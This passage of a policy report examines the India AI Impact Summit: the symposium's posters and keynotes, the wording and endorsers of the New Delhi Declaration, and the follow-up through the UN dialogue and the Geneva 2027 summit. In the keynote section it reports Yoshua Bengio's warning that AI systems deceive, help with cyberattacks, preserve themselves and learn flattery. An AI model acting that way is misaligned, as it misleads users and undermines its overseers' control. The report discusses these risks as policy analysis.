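The choice of fields doesn't match India's priorities very well. Seven of the 26 conferences deal with images, graphics or virtual reality. IIIT Hyderabad hosted the symposium's pages on the website of its center for visual computing, which may have influenced the list. Interspeech, a leading conference on speech technology, is missing, although the Indian government considers voice services essential for people who can't read. Speech researchers could still qualify through a paper at one of the language or general AI conferences.

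### Sixty posters and an unpublished list

The ministry received more than 250 submissions and planned to show 60 posters, according to The Tribune's *Research Symposium at India AI Impact Summit draws world's AI minds* (2026). Thirty of the posters were for the Global South track, 15 for an "India Forum Showcase" and 15 for students. The India Forum track was probably for work first presented at Indian conferences, since the organizers called international conferences "global AI forums". If the 250 submissions covered all three tracks, the judges accepted at most 24%.

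IndiaAI and IIIT Hyderabad didn't publish a breakdown by country. AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on democratizing AI* announced research from Africa, Asia and Latin America but gave no numbers for any region. It did report registrations from 135 countries for the summit's three prize competitions.

The tracks suggest that a large share of the posters were Indian. IIIT Hyderabad's *Research Symposium on AI and its Impact (RSAI 2026)* describes the student showcase as being for Indian students, though the ministry wrote more broadly of students from the Global South. If the university was right, and the India Forum posters were also Indian, no more than 30 of the 60 posters could have come from other countries. Indian researchers could also enter the Global South track, and if they took half of its places, 45 of the 60 posters would have been Indian. A host country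 can reasonably feature its own students, but the name "Global South Showcase" suggests a wider spread of countries than the organizers have documented.

The organizers haven't published the titles of the accepted papers, and the government's account of the day doesn't name any posters, authors or results. The research in the main track was already public, because every paper had to have appeared at a conference, but a minister who wants to know what the research found about crop disease or machine translation can't tell which papers to read. The organizers asked every applicant in that track for a link to the final paper, so they could easily fix this by publishing all 30 links on one page.

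### Four keynotes on where AI is going

The day began with speeches by officials and President Alar Karis of Estonia, according to AI Spectrum India. Vaishnaw, the technology minister, said India was concentrating on "AI at the edge", which normally means AI that runs on or near the user's device instead of in a distant data center. But he seemed to mean practical uses more generally, since his examples were business productivity, healthcare, farming and climate change. He asked the researchers for concrete ideas for making AI safe. Later that day he announced a Guinness World Record of more than 250,000 "AI Responsibility Pledges" in 24 hours, according to News On AIR's *Third day of India AI Impact Summit begins with opening ceremony* (2026).

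DQIndia's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact* is the fullest account of the keynotes. It is probably the official release rather than independent reporting, because it opens in the same words as the government's account, NeGD's *India to Champion Edge AI Solutions with Real-World Impact*. AI Spectrum India also covered the talks, but it credits several quotations to labels such as "Keynote Insight" instead of to a person, so those quotations are poor evidence of what anyone said.

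Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, was "on the horizon". He thought AI still needed to learn continuously after training, plan over long periods and perform more consistently across tasks. He also said that science would still need human creativity and hypotheses, according to The Asia Group's *India AI Impact Summit*. In October, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years.

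Yann LeCun, who now runs AMI Labs, was much more skeptical. He argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were far from human-level intelligence because they didn't understand the physical world, had no lasting memory and planned poorly. He was describing the systems of February 2026, and AI has advanced a great deal since. LeCun wanted researchers to build "world models", which predict how a situation will change after an action. A robot with a good world model could predict that pushing a glass would knock it off the table, and so avoid pushing it. LeCun thought such systems would be easier to control, because they could check a plan against safety limits before acting.

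The disagreement matters for a government that is buying chips and training engineers. If Hassabis is right, countries have only a few years to prepare for very capable systems, and slow, voluntary cooperation may come too late. If LeCun is right, the most useful AI may be of a kind that hardly exists yet, and a country would be unwise to build its whole strategy around today's language models. India's shared computing pool is a reasonable investment either way, since researchers can use the same chips to train many kinds of model.

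Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal spoke about systems that behave in ways their developers didn't intend. His examples included deception, help with cyberattacks, and self-preserving behavior, and he warned that AI's abilities were improving faster than the methods for testing and restraining them. Bengio argued that many of these faults are side effects of training. For example, a chatbot trained on people's ratings of its answers will learn to flatter if people rate flattery higher. He proposed moving away from systems that imitate humans and pursue goals, toward models based on scientific reasoning.

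Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, gave the keynote that best fitted the summit's agenda. She wanted countries to design AI strategies around their own priorities, languages and data, with fair access and "sovereign capability". She also treated safety frameworks as part of inclusive development, although the February definitions of the three themes had weakened that connection.

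Safety was therefore far more prominent at the symposium than in the summit's official results. Bengio raised dangers closely related to loss of control, and LeCun, who disagreed with Hassabis about much else, also thought the safety controls on current systems were too weak. Governments had these warnings before the leaders met but still left loss of control out of the declaration.

### Another symposium across the city

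Some of the research most relevant to the summit was on the programme of another event that day, the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS), which met at the India International Centre. Liz Orembo and Kola Ijasan were due to present their paper "Democratisation for who?" in a session called "Democratising AI Resources", according to Research ICT Africa's *RIA at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). They argue that people need access to civic data (information about public life and government) if AI is to give them more power.

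Their argument would have been useful to the working group on AI resources, which was mostly concerned with what developers need. A startup wants datasets to train a model, while a citizens' group might want a city's spending records to find out why its district has no clinic. Both want open data, but a government could satisfy the startup by releasing thousands of crop photographs without publishing its accounts.

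Both symposia were all-day events, so nobody could attend both in full. Alanoca and Okolo argue that as official summits narrow their focus, side events such as PAIRS, the Global South AI Research Colloquium and AI Safety Connect have become more formal meeting places for researchers on AI ethics and safety, especially those with no voice on the main agenda. Bengio's keynote is a partial exception because it put safety research on the main programme, but he is one of the most famous researchers in the field. Less well-known researchers had to get in through the poster tracks, where the list of eligible conferences disadvantaged those who study ethics and participation.

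### Little connection to the working groups

The ministry's list of symposium topics covered the subjects of six of the seven working groups. It left out democratizing AI resources, the subject of the PAIRS session. This may have been an oversight, but access to data and compute affects researchers more directly than almost anything else on the agenda.

The symposium shared subjects with the working groups but ran separately and had no documented influence on their work. The last group to meet in person had done so on January 20, four weeks earlier. The leaders met the day after the symposium, too soon for its discussions to lead to an agreed change in an international text.

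The science group had its own event for researchers, the January conclave in Mumbai. The conclave included a closed session for the group's members. The Press Information Bureau (2026) credited the conclave with "laying strong groundwork" for the summit.

The organizers had an earlier chance to connect the two. Authors had to submit their finished posters by January 5, three days before the science group met and 15 days before the resilience group did. IndiaAI could have sent each group the relevant posters. For instance, a paper on running language models with less power would have suited the resilience group. Neither IndiaAI nor IIIT Hyderabad described any such step, although the ministry had said it wanted closer ties between researchers and decision-makers.

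By December 2026 there was little public sign of proceedings or of research projects begun at the symposium. AI Spectrum India reported a "shared commitment" to stronger research partnerships but named no partner or project. Informal collaborations may well have started over the posters, as they often do at conferences, but these can take a year or more to produce a paper. A public list of authors would make them easier to trace and give the planned network of AI science institutions a first group of researchers to bring together.

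## From the working groups to the New Delhi Declaration

Diplomats had finished the New Delhi Declaration before the researchers met on February 18. The Indian government published no drafts, but several dates from the drafting are in internal papers of the European Union, which needed its member states' approval before it could endorse the text.

### A text finished before the leaders arrived

In mid-January the European Commission told member states it intended to join discussions on a declaration, according to the Council of the European Union's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026). National officials had it on their agenda for January 22, two days after the last working group met in Bengaluru.

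On February 10 those officials received a "revised" text, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It is almost identical to the final version from India's Ministry of External Affairs. The later changes corrected grammar, turned "complimentarily" into "complementarity" and removed a blank left for the number of countries. The revised text already had all seven sections, the outcome documents and the verbs attached to them nine days before the leaders' plenary. The word "revised" implies an earlier version, but it isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what any government added or struck out.

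Three days later, the Council of the European Union circulated the same wording for approval in *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), with the letters A, B and C as placeholders for the endorsing countries. EU officials classed it as a "non-binding instrument". The Council planned to use a written procedure, in which governments approve a text in writing without debating it in a meeting.

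Finishing early is normal when dozens of governments have to clear a text at home, but it meant that the summit had no influence on its declaration. Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026) reports that several speakers at the leaders' plenary wanted governments to cooperate to stop AI from concentrating power and wealth in a few nations. The declaration doesn't mention concentration, and adding it at that point would have meant reopening a text that other governments had already cleared.

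By February 20, EU governments had had the full text of the declaration for ten days, but the public knew very little about its contents. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke that day of "huge consensus" but declined to give details, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. Shortly before publication, TIME could report only one line of the text, from an EU press release.

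The declaration is about 900 words long and gives each working group one short section. The preamble lists the seven subjects in the organizers' original order, starting with human capital, but the sections move AI resources, India's central concern, from sixth place to first and human capital from first to sixth. The change in order doesn't affect what anyone has to do.

### What each verb commits a government to

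Governments did not annex the groups' documents to the declaration, so the documents' status depends almost entirely on the verbs the declaration uses for them. The last column shows how many governments or organizations endorsed a document separately. Those figures come from Singh and colleagues for the Charter, the Centre for Public Policy Research for the Trusted AI Commons, and the Coalition for Sustainable AI for the resilience principles.

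| Working group | Outcome in the declaration | Governments' wording | Separate endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Guiding principles for reskilling; playbook on AI workforce development | "take note of" both | None reported |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | An unnamed platform for sharing knowledge and practices | "take note of the development of" the platform | None reported |
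| Safe and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons and its guidance note | "recognize the development of" the Commons, "as well as" the note | 22 countries and UNICEF |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles; playbook on resilient infrastructure | "recognize" that the principles "would guide us"; "take note of" the playbook | 22 countries (principles) |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note of" | None reported |
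| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note of" | 25 countries and organizations |
| AI for economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | "take note of" | None reported |

A government that takes note of a document doesn't promise to follow it or even say it agrees. For the inclusion group's platform, governments acknowledged only that it was being built.

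"Recognize" is slightly more supportive, because a government that recognizes something accepts it as a fact. But endorsers recognize only that the Trusted AI Commons is under development, and none of them has to contribute a tool to it or use one.

The resilience principles got the strongest wording, since "would guide us" refers to the governments' own future conduct, but the phrase sets no deadline or measure. Suppose an endorsing government cuts its AI training budget, ignores both commons and buys an unusually power-hungry system for its tax office. Only the purchase is hard to reconcile with what the government endorsed, and a journalist could cite the principles to criticize it. The government could reply that the principles had guided its decision and that no smaller system would do the job.

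Elsewhere in the text, governments "remain committed" to their shared aspirations and "look forward" to turning them into concrete actions. They use "we will" only once, to promise to work "to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty".

The declaration could mention many documents and still attract many supporters because governments could endorse each document separately. The three documents with known figures each have roughly a quarter as many supporters as the declaration. If the declaration had required governments to adopt the Charter, many of those that had not endorsed it might have stayed away. The wording "take note of" let them support the declaration without endorsing the Charter.

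Readers can easily miss the difference. A May 2026 policy brief from South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, treats the Charter, the Trusted AI Commons and the resilience principles all as things the declaration "takes note of".

### Words that changed and words that are missing

The organizers called one group "Safe and Trusted AI", but its section in the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". Both changes were already in the February 10 draft.

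In the New Delhi Declaration, governments recognize the importance of "security in AI systems", industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The words "safe", "safety", "risk", "harm", "transparency" and "accountability" do not appear, although India's press office had listed the last two among this group's subjects.

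Security usually means protecting a system from attackers, or a country from people who misuse such a system. Safety also covers harm that nobody intended. Welfare software that wrongly refuses a family its benefits may be secure, but it isn't safe to rely on. The declaration does contain the phrase "trustworthy and robust", which could cover some of these failures, but a government could choose to read it more narrowly.

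None of the published papers gives a reason for the change. As background, Singh and colleagues note that the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and that the United States replaced its safety institute with a Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. They also write that India did not push to include safety in the declaration. That leaves open whether another government objected to the word or nobody asked for it.

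The change from "inclusion" to "access" has had less attention, and it extends beyond the heading, as the words "inclusion" and "inclusive" appear nowhere in the declaration. The declaration refers simply to AI's potential to uplift "all sections of society". The group's own product, the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, is far more specific. In a passage quoted by the South Centre, its founders want people to take part equally "across languages, abilities, genders, geographies, and cultures".

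Access is a lower standard than inclusion. A woman in rural Bihar has access to a voice service once she has a phone and a signal. Inclusion also depends on whether the service understands her dialect and whether anyone like her had a say in its design. The declaration also omits "Global South" and "developing countries" and refers to "all countries" instead, although governments had mentioned developing countries even at Bletchley Park.

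Some summaries put the missing words back. Telangana Today wrote that the declaration emphasizes "inclusive growth", and Singh and colleagues describe its approach as "voluntary, inclusive, and ethical", though only "voluntary" appears in the text. Indian officials still use this vocabulary too. In Geneva in July, the junior foreign minister Kirti Vardhan Singh promised an AI future that was "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive", according to IANS. He said the summit had reflected the principles of human oversight, human rights and preventing misuse. Speakers in New Delhi may well have raised all three, but none of them is in the declaration.

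### From 70 endorsers to 92

The organizers were expected to publish the declaration on Friday, February 20, but waited until Saturday. The Indian government said they wanted more signatories, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. On Friday, Vaishnaw had more than 70 and hoped to pass 80.

The published totals then kept rising:

- On February 21, Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organizations. News On AIR gave the total, 88, so the two early figures agree.
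- By February 23 the total was 89, according to MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026).
- Telangana Today later reported 91.
- The foreign ministry's list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD).

An early copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade lacks Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala. Those three would account exactly for the rise from 89 to 92, so the figures differ mostly because some countries joined late, though a few are mistakes. In one essay, Singh and colleagues count 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, but the 92 already includes both organizations.

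Every member of the G7 and the EU endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, including the United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign in Paris. China also endorsed it, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. The total was 32 countries higher than the 58 in Paris.

The list has weaker coverage of the Global South, which the summit was meant to represent. Research ICT Africa, a policy research organization, puts 75% of the signatories in the Global South and 35% in the Global North, but these shares add up to 110%. On the final list, 43 of the 90 countries are in Europe or are the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea or Israel. The other 47 are just over half, even counting Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Twelve of Africa's 54 countries are on the list. South Africa is missing, as is Nigeria, which helped lead the inclusion group.

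### Did weak terms buy the breadth?

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, thought the length of the list was a bad sign. Kak called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" and said American support in particular showed that its agenda was "AI-industry approved", Khaleej Times reported.

The New Delhi text's lack of binding force can't fully explain why the United States signed it, because the Paris statement wasn't binding either and the United States refused to sign that. The content may have mattered more. American officials had disliked the Paris text's emphasis on inclusivity and the environment, and the New Delhi text contains neither "inclusive" nor "climate". But it does cover energy efficiency, international cooperation and wider access to AI, so it doesn't simply reflect American preferences. No published evidence shows that the United States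 asked for any particular change.

Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) treats the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal structures for governing AI worldwide. Other governments can take this into account, for example by proposing shared tests or datasets before proposing an inspectorate.

An official in a small finance ministry can cite a shared minimum when asking for money for AI training, and a negotiator can start from its agreed language. It could also give rivals a reason to keep talking. But these benefits depend on people using the text, and the two largest AI powers soon put their effort elsewhere. In June, the United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement on a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization,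 which China had proposed. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes both. Chinese officials also released a collection of successful AI uses from more than 20 countries, much like the Global AI Impact Commons that China had taken note of in February.

Broad agreement on these terms is good evidence of what almost everyone is willing to say about AI, but it gives little indication of what any of them will do.

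### How observers judged the summit

Observers largely agree that India changed the summits' agenda. Singh and colleagues, writing in April, see the summit as proof that a country from the Global South can set the terms of a major negotiation on technology and win wide support for them. The South Centre calls the summit a "defining global inflection point". Research ICT Africa is much less enthusiastic, but it also credits the organizers with an agenda closer to the public interest and with support from a more representative group of countries.

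Commentators disagree about what the declaration achieved. Research ICT Africa judges its commitments "minimal and operationally thin" and says investment overshadowed them. It finds little on how countries would fill gaps in infrastructure, computing capacity or funding, and the text indeed attaches no money to any of the seven subjects. Nolan similarly found the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

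The New Delhi Declaration does not commit its signatories to adopting frameworks for "interoperable, sovereign AI" or for digital public infrastructure that works across borders, although Research ICT Africa writes that it does.

Its most useful comparison is with earlier summits. Governments left Bletchley Park and Seoul with new safety institutes, and Paris with a coalition on AI's environmental impact, but New Delhi produced no new coalition of middle powers. Supporters become a coalition only when they meet, share work or pay for something together, and by December 2026 the 22 countries behind the Trusted AI Commons and the 25 supporters of the Charter had shown little public sign of doing so.

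As a remedy, the South Centre proposes connecting the summits to the United Nations. In New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. The fund would address the gap that Research ICT Africa identified, but it would rely on voluntary financing, and the New Delhi Declaration does not mention it.

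Carnegie India helped prepare the summit, and the South Centre promotes developing countries' interests, so both had reasons to welcome it. Even so, both say that the results still have to be put into practice. The South Centre wants "concrete commitments", including money to help developing countries take part in future meetings.

### No duty to report

The declaration doesn't require endorsing governments to report on their progress, sets no review date, and gives nobody the job of checking what they have done.

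The companies' separate commitments come closer. They include a deadline for findings on usage, and progress reports are expected through channels such as the G7's voluntary Hiroshima framework. The G7 updated that framework in May 2026, but its leaders didn't mention it in the texts they adopted at Évian in June, according to Tanner and colleagues.

Before the next summit, each group's lead countries could write two pages on who had joined their project, how much it had spent and who had used it. This would take little work. The South Centre has called for a broader review of all the summits' outcomes and how far governments have carried them out.

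### The UN dialogue of July 2026

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. The UN General Assembly had created the dialogue in 2025, before the New Delhi summit, where its organizers held one of their preparatory consultations. In the South Centre's view, the dialogue could build on the declaration's priorities in its work on infrastructure, technology transfer and training.

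The consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, produced some of the best evidence available on whether India had chosen the right agenda. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group of participants to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. India had therefore judged governments' priorities well, but the result also supports the complaint that its declaration left out what many researchers, companies and civil society groups consider most urgent.

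The dialogue had four themes: AI's opportunities and effects, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. The AI divide was the core of India's agenda. The last two themes restored wording that governments had left out in February. Guterres also made requests that were more specific than anything in the declaration, including a pledge on child safety and renewable power for all AI data centers by 2030.

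A new scientific panel presented its first report at the meeting. Yoshua Bengio, who had warned the New Delhi symposium about deceptive AI systems, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also concluded that the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how the technology develops, as well as unequal access to it. Critics had made a similar distinction between access and power before the summit, but in the declaration governments refer only to access and affordability.

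Brookings and its partners discussed the dialogue with experts on July 23. More than one participant saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. The Indian government had said roughly the same about its own summit. Others found the dialogue abstract. Its future is uncertain because it has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

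### What Switzerland is keeping

The next summit will be in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, about a month after the New York session. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The first of its two priorities is AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all", which overlaps with India's progress theme. The second is "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", which returns the word "safe" to the official agenda.

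In their August announcements, Swiss officials mentioned neither the three themes nor the seven working groups. The groups have no announced role in the preparations, which consist of a series of events called "Road to Geneva", open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Unless Switzerland or India gives the groups new work, they will not be there to help keep their documents in use.

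Some of the Indian summit's topics are likely to continue under other names. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss official who took part in the inclusion group's Hyderabad meeting, said in New Delhi that Geneva would build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits (*From New Delhi to Geneva*). He also promised to help less well-resourced communities navigate the many international forums on AI. In July the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said the participation of developing countries was one of the issues his government wants to emphasize, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Rösti also wanted AI governance that works in practice and is firmly based on human rights.

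Relations between the two hosts are close. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, visited New Delhi in October and called India a key partner for the summit, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). In the first week of December, the two countries held a roundtable in Bengaluru on "public, inclusive and trustworthy" AI infrastructure, according to IANS's *India, Switzerland look at closer ties on AI infrastructure* (2026). Its subjects included access to computing, data governance and sustainable data centers, according to Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* (2026). Access to computing and sustainable data centers come straight from the working groups on AI resources and resilience, but a bilateral roundtable doesn't commit the summit's other participants.

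The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed CERN from 2016 to 2025, to lead the preparations. Carnegie India modelled its proposal for an international auditing body on CERN, so Gianotti would know better than most what running one involves. Swiss officials haven't said they support the idea. They want partnerships with "a lasting impact beyond the summit", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and say sponsors won't influence the agenda or political outcomes. Critics will probably hold them to that after the complaints of corporate capture in New Delhi.

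Geneva will host the summit in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. Governments could agree on a schedule for reviewing the New Delhi documents at both summits, but they haven't announced one.
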